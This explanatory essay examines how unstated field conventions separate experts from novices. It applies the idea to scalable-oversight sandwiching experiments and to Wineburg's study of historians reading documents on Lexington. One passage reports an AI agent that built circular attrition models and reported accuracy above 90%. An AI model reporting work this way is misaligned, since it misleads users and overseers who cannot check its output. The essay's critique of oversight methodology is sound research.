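# Domain conventions and the expert–novice gap on underspecified tasks

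## Underspecified requests and the conventions that complete them

An underspecified request leaves open choices that affect whether the result is acceptable. Most requests at work are underspecified. A newspaper editor who asks for 600 words on last night's council meeting would reject many 600-word texts about it. Everyday requests to software have the same gaps. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a test of AI agents, gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space", which nobody means to cover active projects or files without a backup. Experienced people fill such gaps using the conventions of their field, which are shared and usually unstated expectations about how to meet a kind of request. Newcomers have to guess, and sometimes they do not notice that a choice has been left open.

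In an invented example, volunteers publish a code library that other programmers build into their products. Its parse_date function turns text such as "3 May 2021" into a date. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, posts a request: "parse_date crashes on an empty string, please fix." Two people offer to do it. One has contributed to the project for years. The other is a good student who knows the programming language well but has never worked on shared code. Before starting, each writes down what they think the request includes.

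| Item | Newcomer's list | Experienced contributor's list | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash stops | Yes | Yes | The request itself |
| A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | No | Yes | Disciplinary default |
| An empty string gives the same result as any other unreadable date | No | Yes | Codebase convention |
| The function keeps its name and arguments | No; renames a confusing argument | Yes | Disciplinary default, partly codebase convention |
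| The new lines follow the project's formatting | No | Yes | Codebase convention |
| Only a few lines change | No; tidies the whole file | Yes | Genre norm |

Both contributors fix the crash, but the maintainer accepts one change and sends back the newcomer's. The newcomer renamed an argument, which breaks outside programs that use the old name. The newcomer also tidied the file, so someone must now read two hundred changed lines to review a three-line repair. The request mentions neither problem, so reading it more closely would not have helped.

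### Three kinds of convention

A codebase convention applies to a single software project. It might cover how the project's authors format code or what its functions return when they cannot parse their input. The closest equivalent outside software is a newspaper's house style, which sets rules that a reporter from another paper could not deduce, such as whether to print "10%" or "ten per cent".

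A genre norm is a convention for a particular type of document. News stories follow the "inverted pyramid", with the most important facts first, so an editor who requests a story on a council meeting expects the vote at the top and the opening remarks at the bottom, if they appear at all. *Differences in Writers' Initial Task Representations* (Carey, Flower et al., 1989) describes this format as a ready-made set of goals and criteria that saves an experienced journalist from working out what each story requires from scratch. A bug fix submitted for review is also a type of document, and one of its norms is that the change should be small.

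A disciplinary default is part of a field's methods. A physics student calculating how long a stone takes to fall from a tower leaves out air resistance without asking. Similarly, programmers on very different projects expect a bug fix to come with a test.

Some conventions are partly disciplinary and partly specific to a codebase. Programmers generally agree that fixing a function should not break code that already calls it, but each project decides which functions outsiders may rely on. The distinction still matters, because a programmer who changes jobs keeps the disciplinary defaults but has to learn a new set of codebase conventions.

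Medical students can know the outline of an oral case presentation and still misunderstand what doctors expect from it. In these presentations, a student or doctor describes a patient to colleagues without reading from a text, under standard headings that run from the chief complaint to the management plan. Chan (2015), in *The oral case presentation*, reviews research in which students treated the headings as a fixed template, while doctors expected speakers to keep the basic structure and adapt the rest to the case and the audience. The two groups may also disagree about the purpose of the presentation. According to *Real-Time Peer-to-Peer Observation and Feedback Lead to Improvement in Oral Presentation Skills*, students tend to see it as delivering data for someone else to interpret, while supervising physicians see it as a chance to argue for or against particular diagnoses. A student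 can therefore recite every finding in the right order and still not make the argument the supervisor expects.

### What a novice may lack

That student's trouble is with task reading, which is what a person takes a request to ask for, including what would count as done well. Topic knowledge is the facts and methods a person needs to carry out the task once they have read it. Skill in execution is the practiced ability to use that knowledge. A contributor who does not know what an empty string is lacks topic knowledge. One who knows that the maintainer wants a test, and how tests work, but writes a test that the broken code also passes, lacks skill. The newcomer who renamed the argument may have plenty of both.

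Research on programmers contains examples of each kind. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, reviews a study in which over half of 30 novices seem to have lacked topic knowledge, thinking of recursion, where a function calls itself, as an ordinary loop. In another study in the review, experts and novices were given a documentation task. The experts put three times as many comments in header files, which declare what a piece of code offers to the rest of the program, as in the code files themselves. The novices did exactly the reverse. Putting a comment in one file rather than another takes no advanced training, so the novices probably had a different idea of what the comments were for. Feitelson conjectures that experts have struggled with other people's code and learned that general explanations help more than remarks on single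 lines.

Writing researchers have directly studied how people interpret tasks, which they call "task representation". Carey and colleagues gave five writing teachers and seven students an hour to write about their job for *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls, and had them think aloud as they worked. The researchers chose the assignment because it was "ill-structured", meaning that the writers had to define the problem for themselves before they could solve it. One student got stuck on the definition, asking, "When they say my job what do they mean?" It could be a present job, a past one or one the student hoped to have.

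Writers who planned for audience and purpose before writing their first sentence tended to get higher scores from raters. Experience did not reliably predict this planning. The teachers did not plan significantly more than the students, and only two of the five teachers fit the profile the researchers expected of experts. With twelve writers, the study is decent evidence that people interpret the same assignment differently and that these interpretations are related to the quality of the text, but weak evidence that experience leads to better interpretations.

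### Why conventions go unsaid

One of the teachers made only two planning statements before starting to write, and at the same time muttered a reminder not to forget the audience. An observer could not tell from this whether the teacher had no interpretation of the task or had one too familiar to need stating. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the second possibility more generally in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), writing that there are things "we know but cannot tell". For example, a cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually has no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it happens.

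The explanation rests on two ways of being aware of something. People attend to a whole, such as the ride or the stroke in a ball game, and rely on its particulars without attending to them. A player who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi extended the account from bodily skills to judgment. The lists of symptoms that medical students learn from a textbook are useless until the students learn to apply them at the bedside. On this account, the experienced contributor attends to the repair and relies on a sense of what a finished repair looks like. The contributor may well leave things out when asked to describe that sense.

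Riding a bicycle is a misleading model for a rule such as "add a test", though, since anyone can say the rule in three words. Polanyi allowed that people can make tacit knowledge more explicit by attending to the particulars, much as motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, but he thought the result always incomplete. The sociologist of science Harry Collins draws a distinction that fits conventions better. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone took the trouble, from somatic tacit knowledge, which lies in what the body can do, and collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he calls the relational kind the key to telling the three apart. Much of what the newcomer missed looks relational, since the old hands could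 have written it down but never did because everyone they worked with already knew it.

If so, somebody could write a convention sheet, a list of a field's usual expectations that contains no topic facts and no answers. A study of surgeons suggests that such a sheet might be incomplete. Researchers videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and checked the lessons against a full list of steps compiled with the help of three more surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014) reports that the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps and 73% of the decision steps. In interviews about the same procedure, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when the interviewer used techniques for drawing out automatic knowledge. The study had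 only three teachers, and the steps of an operation are not conventions. But a convention sheet that one expert writes from memory probably has similar gaps, and even careful questioning may leave a third of the material missing.

### Sandwiching and the expert–novice gap

How much novices lose by misreading tasks has become a practical question in AI research. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors at the task. Methods for doing this are hard to test because someone has to be able to tell whether the supervision worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which uses a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model, researchers look for ways to help them reproduce the experts' judgments, and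 the experts check the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research design. In its medical example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts judge how far they succeeded only after the non-experts are satisfied with the result. The design assumes that the non-experts understand the task and lack some other skill or knowledge.

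The expert–novice gap is the difference between experts' and novices' scores on the same task, and sandwiching uses it as a small model of the distance between people and future AI systems. Part of the gap may come from how novices read the task. This reading component is the part that closes when novices learn the field's conventions and nothing else. If experts score 80 on some task, novices 50, and novices who have read a convention sheet 62, the gap is 30 points and the reading component is 12, or 40% of the gap. The other 18 points reflect topic knowledge, skill and whatever the sheet left out. An ordinary sandwiching experiment cannot measure the reading component, because Bowman and colleagues bar non-experts from any expert help, including written material, which rules out a convention sheet.

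### Whether conventions are just more knowledge

One objection to dividing the gap this way is that "task reading" may only be a second name for some of what experts know. Knowing that a repair needs a test is a kind of knowledge, as is knowing what an empty string is, and experts have more of both.

A sentence or a page of instruction can supply a missing convention, whereas missing topic knowledge can take a course of study to acquire. In *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, Wallace and Hayes (1991) compared two groups of first-year college students who revised the same text. One group was simply asked to make it better. The other first had eight minutes of instruction in global revision, which means reworking a text as a whole and not just its sentences. The instructed students' texts contained significantly more global revision, and judges rated them significantly better. The experiment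 was small, with 38 students according to Wallace and Hayes's 1990 report on it, and the instruction presumably taught some technique. But hardly anyone learns to write in eight minutes, so most of the ability must have been there already, in students who took "make it better" to mean something narrower.

A follow-up is more telling because the treatment failed for one group. In *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, Wallace, Hayes and colleagues (1996) prompted students to revise their own college application letters globally, and the drafts improved more than those of students who got no prompt. When they repeated the treatment with students who had low verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, they found no improvement. The natural explanation is that the first group could already revise well and had misread the request, while the second lacked a skill that no prompt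 supplies. This suggests that conventions are not simply more knowledge of the ordinary kind. Flower, who also worked on the *Seventeen* study, takes a similar view of students' early difficulties at college in *About Writing*, describing freshmen as learning the conventions and expectations of a community they have just joined rather than as simply lacking skills.

The 1996 result also complicates the measurement. If a convention sheet doesn't help a group of novices, they may have already read the task correctly, or they may have been unable to use the sheet's information. The size of the reading component therefore depends on which novices take part.

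The cause of the gap also affects what closing it proves. Suppose an AI assistant raises the novices' score from 50 to 62. If a convention sheet would have done the same, the assistant may have taught them nothing about medicine, only that good advice says when to see a doctor. If the sheet makes no difference but the assistant does, the novices have probably gained topic knowledge or skill from a model whose answers they could not check themselves, which is much closer to what scalable oversight is supposed to achieve.

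The reading component is not necessarily noise to discard. A commenter on Cotra's post compared the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should do and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter would expect an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract. People who supervise very capable AI may be in the owner's position, unsure what to ask for and unable to check what they get.

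The distinction is also blurry. Medical students receive rules for presenting a case, but Chan reports that the simple ones sometimes confuse them more than they help. This fits Polanyi's view that instruction works only as far as the pupil's own effort bridges the gap between the words and the performance, and that in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. By the test of remedies, a convention that people can learn only through practice counts as skill. The reading component covers the conventions that someone can put into words and a novice can use from the words alone.

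## What sandwiching studies assume about how participants read the task

Bowman and colleagues define the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment as people who "understand the task and are well aligned" (they make an honest effort) but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Under this definition, novices read the task correctly from the start, and the whole expert–novice gap comes from topic knowledge and skill. Whether real novices fit this definition depends on the task. The 2022 experiment used tasks that almost anyone would read correctly, and a 2026 study of open-ended work gave its novices the correct reading.

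### The rule against expert input

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal concerned "fuzzy" tasks rather than exam questions. These are tasks where nobody can write a simple program to score the result, such as giving health advice or telling stories. In one sample project, people who cannot code try to get a model to write short functions as well as a model trained on feedback from expert software engineers. In another, people who know very little economics or physics do the same for long answers to questions in the field. In a third, people who speak only one of two languages supervise translations between them. All of these outputs have conventions. For example, someone who cannot code can run a function and see whether it solves the puzzle it was written for, but probably won't wonder what it does with an empty input.

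One commenter on Cotra's post warned that people may not understand what they want in enough detail "to even ask the right questions". Cotra agreed that work that looks good without being good was a major problem. Cotra also endorsed a stricter version of the experiment, in which experts are "completely and totally absent from the training process", and wrote that the post should have emphasized this more.

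Bowman and colleagues bar non-experts from getting expert help but let them use any other tool, including the untrustworthy model. They do this because the experiment rehearses a future in which AI systems outperform the best human experts and people have no straightforward way to be certain that their decisions are right. A technique that relies on asking a doctor would be no use as practice for it.

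The rule also keeps novices from consulting the people who could tell them what a finished answer looks like. Cotra's post is a little less strict. She includes working out how to train the human workers among the likely methods, and she praises an earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts partly for the training and feedback its workers got. A convention sheet, which Bowman and colleagues' rule excludes, could count as worker training there.

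### Three parties and two loops

The experts have all the skill and knowledge needed to oversee the task, and their judgment is the upper bound on how good supervision can be. The model has most or all of the necessary ability but does not reliably apply it, so it does significantly worse than the experts when simply asked to do the task. The non-experts try to close that gap.

Participants work in what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, adjusting the model or how they question it until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review the result and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The researchers hope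 to find methods that let people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, with no experts to correct them.

Neither loop would catch a misreading of the task. Suppose the non-experts in the medical example take "appropriate advice" to mean a correct diagnosis. They cross-examine the model until its diagnoses are consistent and well supported enough to convince them. The doctors mark the answers down because hardly any mention which symptoms call for an ambulance. The researchers record a failure of the oversight technique, although it did what its users wanted. A better technique in the next round would only make the diagnoses more reliable.

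### Exam questions and five-minute stories

The first experiment, published in November 2022, relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. An answer key replaced the experts, so the tasks had to have one.

One task used 100 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used 100 questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. A data-labeling company recruited five people for each task. They first answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model, and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after answering each question.

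| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The weighted vote combines the participants' answers and gives more weight to confident ones. People with the assistant beat the model alone by about 10 points on both tasks. The largest gain over unaided people was on QuALITY, where the weighted vote rose 36 points, from 50 to 86. The average participant gained 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU, which is still a lot for just talking to the model.

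These figures come from four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group. Without help, the two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, beating the model's best result, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Including the two would probably have broken the requirement that non-experts lack something the model can provide. The researchers enforced that half of their definition by dropping people who knew too much or read too fast. They describe no similar test for the other half, whether participants understood the task, though they hardly needed one with these questions.

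A multiple-choice question removes most of what a novice could misread, because it shows that the answer is one of the listed options. One MMLU question describes a widower who sells farmland under a deed that limits later buyers to single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and asks which of four legal terms fits the restriction. The participant got the assistant to define the terms one at a time, compared the definitions with the deed and correctly chose "negative covenant". If a developer had asked for a letter of advice on the same deed, the writer would have had to decide whether to discuss who could enforce the restriction and whether it might lapse, and how much certainty to express. Lawyers have habits for making these decisions, but the participant didn't need them to answer the exam question.

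The procedure removed most of the remaining ambiguity about the task. Written instructions explained how to use the assistant, how confidence affected the score, and what accuracy to aim for (80% or 90%). Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so anyone who had misunderstood the task would have found out within minutes.

On QuALITY, the experts and novices are even the same sort of people. The questions are meant for any college-educated adult fluent in English, and the expert score of 93.5% comes from readers without a time limit. A comment on Cotra's post had suggested this shortcut of taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time. The resulting gap doesn't come from different interpretations of the task, because a time limit doesn't change anyone's idea of a good answer.

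Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this in the first of their six reasons for caution, which is that "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" are a controlled and relatively unrealistic setting. Even in that setting, their participants found the assistant useful for facts in a story but poor on questions such as what the story's message was, where it tended to invent things.

Later work suggests that topic knowledge explains even more of the MMLU result than it first seemed to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. It fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and accepting the model's answers on the rest, which could beat both the person alone and the model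 alone without any oversight. They then ran two studies of their own and found no overall advantage for the oversight methods they tried. The first study recruited 192 people online and used questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge.

### A vague request for a website

In February 2026, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extended sandwiching to more open-ended work, in which people describe the software they want in everyday language and leave an AI system to build it. The paper restates the three sandwiching roles and drops the requirement that the non-expert understand the task. The non-expert now "has intentions but is a weak supervisor". Zhou and colleagues expect a "specification gap", in which users give underspecified instructions because they don't know which constraints matter or can't spare the time to list them.

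The task is to write a product requirements document, which sets out what a piece of software should do before anyone writes code. Zhou and colleagues chose it because judging a whole codebase takes a lot of resources and makes it hard to tell bad code from a misunderstanding of what the user wants. They collected the components of real websites and public information about them, then had a language model write a requirements document for each site in five parts: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. This document represents what the user wants, while the user's opening request is much vaguer, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The study used 37 such cases.

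The system under test first turns the request into a tree, with the document's five parts as the main branches and specific topics as the leaves. It works through the leaves in order and asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. For a Spanish-language news site, it asked which readers mattered most, and the user ranked professionals who follow public affairs ahead of general readers and young activists. It then asked where to invest, and the user chose data-driven journalism. Users give their confidence with each answer. If they reply "DontKnow", the system explains the question in plainer terms. If they reply "DontCare", it moves on or tries another angle. After each leaf, it summarizes the answers and revises the rest of the tree. For the news site, it deleted a planned branch on market analysis. When no leaves remain, a model writes the full document.

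The alignment score is the share of the requirements in the target document that the new document satisfies. If the target contains 40 requirements and the new document covers 24 of them, the score is 0.6. A language model does the marking, and when Zhou and colleagues checked it against two other models, agreement was between 87% and 90%. Human annotators found only 0.5% of the listed requirements unreasonable. These checks are reassuring about consistency but less so about whether the marking matches expert judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) includes results in which a leading model agreed poorly with expert consensus until researchers calibrated it, and argues that agreement between models is no evidence of agreement with experts.

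Zhou and colleagues compared their system to an ordinary free-form conversation with the same model and to a coding tool given only the opening request.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free-form chat | Question tree | Gain over tool | Gain over chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 | 39% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 | 4% | 9% |
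| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% | 54% |

The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract is the rise from 0.359 to 0.554 in the bottom right cell. The baseline for that figure is a conversation that made Gemini perform worse than it did with no conversation. The gain over Gemini CLI is 19%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tree barely beats Claude Code.

Even the 54% depends on which average is used. The overall score is supposed to be the share of requirements satisfied across all five parts, and for five of the nine results it is within 0.003 of the plain mean of the five part scores. It doesn't match for Gemini, whose plain mean is 0.403 for free-form chat and 0.528 for the tree, a gain of 31%. Using plain means also cuts GPT-5's gain over chat from 33% to 18%. The tree still scores higher than chat for all three models, but it is hard to say by how much.

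### Novices who already know what they want

Nearly all of these users were simulated. DeepSeek R1 played an entrepreneur with good business sense and a high-school grasp of technology. Zhou and colleagues also tried Claude and GPT-5 in the role, but neither would answer "DontCare" or "DontKnow" as a non-expert would. On 272 test questions, human annotators gave the same answer 72% of the time, and the simulated user matched 68% of the answers they agreed on. Given how often the annotators disagreed, that seems a fair imitation.

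The simulated entrepreneur is an unusual novice, though, because it receives the entire target document as "your complete requirement" and answers from it. It cannot write code or follow technical terms, but it knows every feature the finished site should have, down to the subscription tiers. A real person with an idea for a recipe site has probably never considered whether users may delete a recipe that others have saved. The simulation removes the novice's technical vocabulary but leaves their reading of the task complete, so it builds in the 2022 assumption more firmly than the exam questions did.

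The effect is clearest with the reply "DontCare". The simulated user must give it whenever a question goes beyond the target document, so it is always correct. A real novice who gives it may have no preference, or may not know that the choice matters, like the newcomer to the code library who saw no harm in renaming an argument. Novices who don't know a convention will often seem to have no preference.

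This affects the study's most ambitious result. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using only the user's replies as feedback and penalizing it for each "DontCare". Scores rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536 when Gemini wrote the documents and from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 did. They call this exciting because feedback from non-experts alone seemed to improve a strong system. But the replies came from the same document that determined the score, so each "DontCare" gave the model a little information about the scoring criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against expert input. With real novices, the same penalty could train a system to stop asking about backups, because few people think they care about them.

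For the human check, one hired non-expert worked through 10 cases with GPT-5, and scores rose as the conversation went on. This person had also been told what the result should satisfy, and worked "based on the given requirements".

### Which requirements went missing

Scores varied across the five parts. Averaged over the three models and three methods, they were 0.65 for the product overview, 0.60 for core functions, 0.54 for non-functional requirements, 0.51 for business rules and 0.42 for user experience. The order of the middle parts differed in some results, but user experience came last in all nine. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users' intentions are harder to infer in the later parts.

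Conventions could be part of the reason. People who ask for a recipe site rarely mention how fast the pages should load or how they should look on a phone, but an experienced product manager would write those things down unasked. The parts with low scores are roughly the ones where a professional relies on habit and an amateur has nothing to say. This is an inference, because the study did not sort the missed requirements by type, and its breakdown of which system features helped covers only the first two parts of the document.

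The two cases Zhou and colleagues publish from the human participant give the idea mixed support. The first was a tool for monitoring how fast a website loads around the world. The finished document had maps, alerts and a settings page, but omitted two requirements, access for other programs and a command-line version for technical staff. Engineers expect both in such a tool, so the omissions look like missed genre norms. In the published excerpt, the system asked about alert style, the meaning of "slow" and geographic coverage, and the participant mostly replied "recommended".

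The second case, a university website, suggests the opposite. The document included single sign-on, role-based access, encryption and regular backups, although in the published exchange the participant had only ranked some goals and preferences. The model added these conventions itself, following an instruction in the tree-creation prompt to expand vague requests using its knowledge of the industry. One requirement it missed was a news center for campus media, which is one university's own choice.

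Many of the targets are particular in this way. The document for the news site requires a fact-checking section and a way for readers to write in by WhatsApp, because the real newspaper has them. No convention would lead an expert to include the WhatsApp channel. A model that has read many requirements documents ought to be good at what they have in common and bad at what only one of them contains, so a low score on user experience may mostly reflect the quirks of 37 websites. The tree also complicates the comparison, because its five branches follow established practice in software engineering. A user who is asked about business rules learns the convention that a requirements document should include them. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore be a reading gain, which the study doesn't separate from the benefit of easier questions.

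### Open-ended work without a check on reading

Other recent work on oversight tends to attribute novices' failures to missing knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a typical example, holds that non-specialists cannot reliably judge an analysis of a geopolitical crisis or a piece of health advice because they lack "structured domain knowledge". That is plausible, but people with the wrong idea of what a sound analysis contains would fail in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses fuzzy research tasks that are hard to supervise, and its first suggestions include choosing and training judges carefully. Judges could learn a field's conventions in training, but showing that this helped would require recording which part of the training was responsible.

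*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on realistic work, though it is not presented as a sandwiching study. In it, 20 professionals at a large technology company received the same deliberately underspecified brief, taken from a hiring test for data scientists. They had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, as the brief stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. The agent's usual solution was circular. It defined "leaving" using the same variables it then used to predict leaving, and reported accuracy above 90%. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this kind of flaw.

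As they thought aloud, experts more often explored the data and broke the problem down before building anything, while participants with little data-science experience more often pasted in the brief and accepted what came back. The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts' but somewhat less valid, at 50% against 59%. The novices may have taken the job to be producing the four items the brief asked for, while the experts took it to be finding out whether the prediction could work at all. One designer, whose notebook was fully complete but who could answer none of the questions about it afterwards, seemed to sense this difference when she or he said that "to complete the task well is a different question entirely."

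Ma and colleagues measured understanding, and experts averaged 51% to the novices' 22%. But they asked their five questions after the work, and most were about the model that the participant and the agent had built. A participant could score low because they misread the brief, did not know why circularity is a problem, or never opened the agent's code. The question closest to the brief was whether the data recorded who had left. Three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices could not answer it, the smallest difference on any of the five questions. That question tested whether participants had noticed a stated fact, and the study did not measure whether they recognized unstated expectations.

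## Historians and high-school students reading the same documents

Ma and colleagues questioned their participants after the work was done, which is too late to find out how they had read the brief. In *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave eight historians and eight high-school seniors the same documents and instruction and had them think aloud as they worked. He wrote about the results at more length in *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), and again in an essay for the American Historical Association (1992).

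The documents concern the Battle of Lexington. On April 19, 1775, British troops marching from Boston to seize military stores at Concord met a company of colonial militia on Lexington's village green. Eight colonists died in the fighting, which began the American Revolution. Each side blamed the other for firing first.

Participants read a letter in which the Massachusetts leader Joseph Warren put the colonists' case to the British public, and a sworn statement by 34 militiamen. They also read accounts by two British officers, a London newspaper report and an entry from the diary of Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale. The last two documents were passages from a 1963 school textbook and Howard Fast's 1961 novel *April Morning*. Wineburg picked documents that contradict each other and told participants that the goal was "to understand what happened at Lexington Green". The instruction is underspecified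 because a reader could follow it by putting together a story or by working out which witnesses to believe.

The students were unusually good. They had taken four years of history, averaged above 1200 on the SAT, and correctly answered at least half of a set of quiz questions that two-thirds of a national sample had missed. Six of the historians had doctorates and two were finishing them. Only four specialized in American history. The others included a medievalist and a specialist in Japan, who knew little more about the Revolution than they remembered from school.

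### Sourcing, corroboration and contextualization

Wineburg identified three habits that separated the groups. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) describes them as the structure for much of the later research.

Sourcing means looking at who wrote a document before reading it. Historians did this 98% of the time and students 31%. Most students read from the first word to the last and treated the author's name as one more piece of information. One American historian read that the colonists had stood in "regular order" and remembered reading about their formation earlier. He turned back, found that the earlier description came from Fast's novel, and burst out laughing: "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!" One student had also distrusted the novel when he first read it, but by the last document he had forgotten his doubts and included details from it in his account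 of the battle.

Corroboration means checking a detail against other documents before accepting it. In the textbook, a handful of farmers "barred the way" and "stood their ground". The militiamen swore that they were dispersing, with their backs turned, when the British fired, and in the London newspaper they left "in great confusion". Wineburg writes that neither side's accounts show the militia standing its ground. This is slightly too strong, since one British officer recalled that the colonists did not seem willing to disperse. Readers can discover the textbook's conflict with the other accounts only by comparing the documents, which students rarely did.

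Contextualization means placing a document in its time and circumstances. In his letter, Warren professes loyalty to the king and blames the king's ministers for the bloodshed. The medievalist read this as an attempt to win over people in England by separating the crown from its government. Darrel, who knew the most history of the eight students, read the professions of loyalty as "appeasement". He knew that the colonies declared independence a year later and assumed that they had intended it all along. Warren could not have known that outcome, and knowing it made the letter harder for Darrel to understand.

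None of this came from poor reading in the ordinary sense, since the students could find the main idea of a document, predict what came next and answer questions about it. But no student mentioned that the textbook passage first calls the colonists "embattled farmers", then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally patriots, without quotation marks. Wineburg traces the difference to beliefs about what texts are for. Most of the students thought that a text carries information and that a reader's job is to take it in, so they "learned the material". That is what understanding a document usually means in a history class, where the main text is a textbook that is seldom tentative. The historians took the same instruction to mean that they should question the documents as testimony.

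### Rankings and quiz scores

At the end, participants ranked the eight documents by how trustworthy they were as historical sources.

| Measure | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the source first | 98% | 31% |
| Average correlation between two people's rankings | .65 | .14 |
| Ranked a British officer's diary first or second | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Position of the textbook | Last, below the novel | At or near the top for three students |

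A correlation of 1 would mean that two people ranked the documents in the same order, and 0 would mean that their orders were unrelated. The historians' correlation of .65 is high for people whose fields ranged from British penal history to French art. They all trusted the diary of an officer who admitted that his men "were so wild they could hear no orders", presumably because he had no reason to invent something so embarrassing. Darrel ranked the textbook first because it was "just reporting the facts".

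The students' agreement of .14 fits less well with the idea that they brought school conventions to the task. If they had all followed a rule such as "trust the textbook", they would have agreed with one another. Three of them may have followed it. The rest seem to have had no settled idea of what makes a source trustworthy.

Wineburg also quizzed the historians on facts from a leading American history textbook, such as who George Grenville was and what the Olive Branch Petition was. Three of the four Americanists knew most of the answers, and the fourth scored under 60%. The other four averaged 35%, with the Asian specialist and the medievalist scoring under 20%. (In the longer 1991 article, the medievalist answered a third of the questions, and Wineburg does not explain the difference.) Two of the students scored higher than one of the historians.

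Yet the historians with low scores read much as their colleagues did. Stiles had called the militiamen "peasants" and the British commander "a good man in a bad cause". The specialist in Japan inferred that Stiles was an educated man, probably a clergyman, who felt closer to the British officer than to the farmers on his own side. Her habit of asking who is speaking led her to a good question, but she may have been wrong about his sympathies. Wineburg points out that "peasant" could simply mean someone who worked the land, and suspects that modern readers associate the word with Marx.

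Her inference also drew on knowledge the quiz did not test, including the background of British officers and the kind of person who ran an eighteenth-century college. Historians who know little about the Revolution still know a lot about the past, so judging by the quiz alone overstates how much these four historians achieved through reading habits.

### Choosing the most accurate picture

After the documents, Wineburg showed everyone three pictures of the battle and asked which one "most accurately depicted what went on at Lexington". The historians disliked the question. The medievalist said he would decide even though it was impossible to decide. The historian of Britain complained that the pictures left out what mattered most, which was why the British were there. One Americanist chose a picture and then went through its inconsistencies in detail. The students generally looked the pictures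 over and picked one without qualification, and few went back to the documents. Wineburg concludes that historians treated the task as an exercise in "exploring the limits of what could be known", whereas students treated it as a multiple-choice test.

The Asian specialist and one of the students chose the same picture, in which the colonists stand high on a hill, so scoring only their choices would have missed how differently they reasoned. She warned that no document mentioned a hill, while he made the hill part of his explanation, saying that the militia needed somewhere to hide "where they can't be shot".

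This is the clearest case in the study of two groups reading one instruction as different tasks, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. A 17-year-old asked by an adult researcher to pick a picture will pick one, while a professor can argue with the question. The students' answer was also reasonable, since the instruction asked for a choice and did not invite doubts. An extra sentence asking how sure anybody could be might have brought out doubts the students had kept to themselves. Wineburg gave both groups the same instruction throughout, so he could not tell how much of the difference such a sentence would remove.

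### A historian outside his own period

*Reading Abraham Lincoln* (Wineburg, 1998) looked more closely at what experts can do when they lack topic knowledge. Two history professors thought aloud as they read seven documents about slavery and race to understand Lincoln's views on race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War. The other worked on a different part of American history and had not studied the period extensively since his doctoral examinations.

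| | Lincoln specialist | Other historian |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent reading | 165 | 110 |
| Minutes until he had defined the key issues | 4 | 43 |
| Share of comments that supplied context | 61% | 31% |
| Questions, puzzlement and admitted gaps | 7 | 21 |
| Links back to earlier documents | 3 | 20 |

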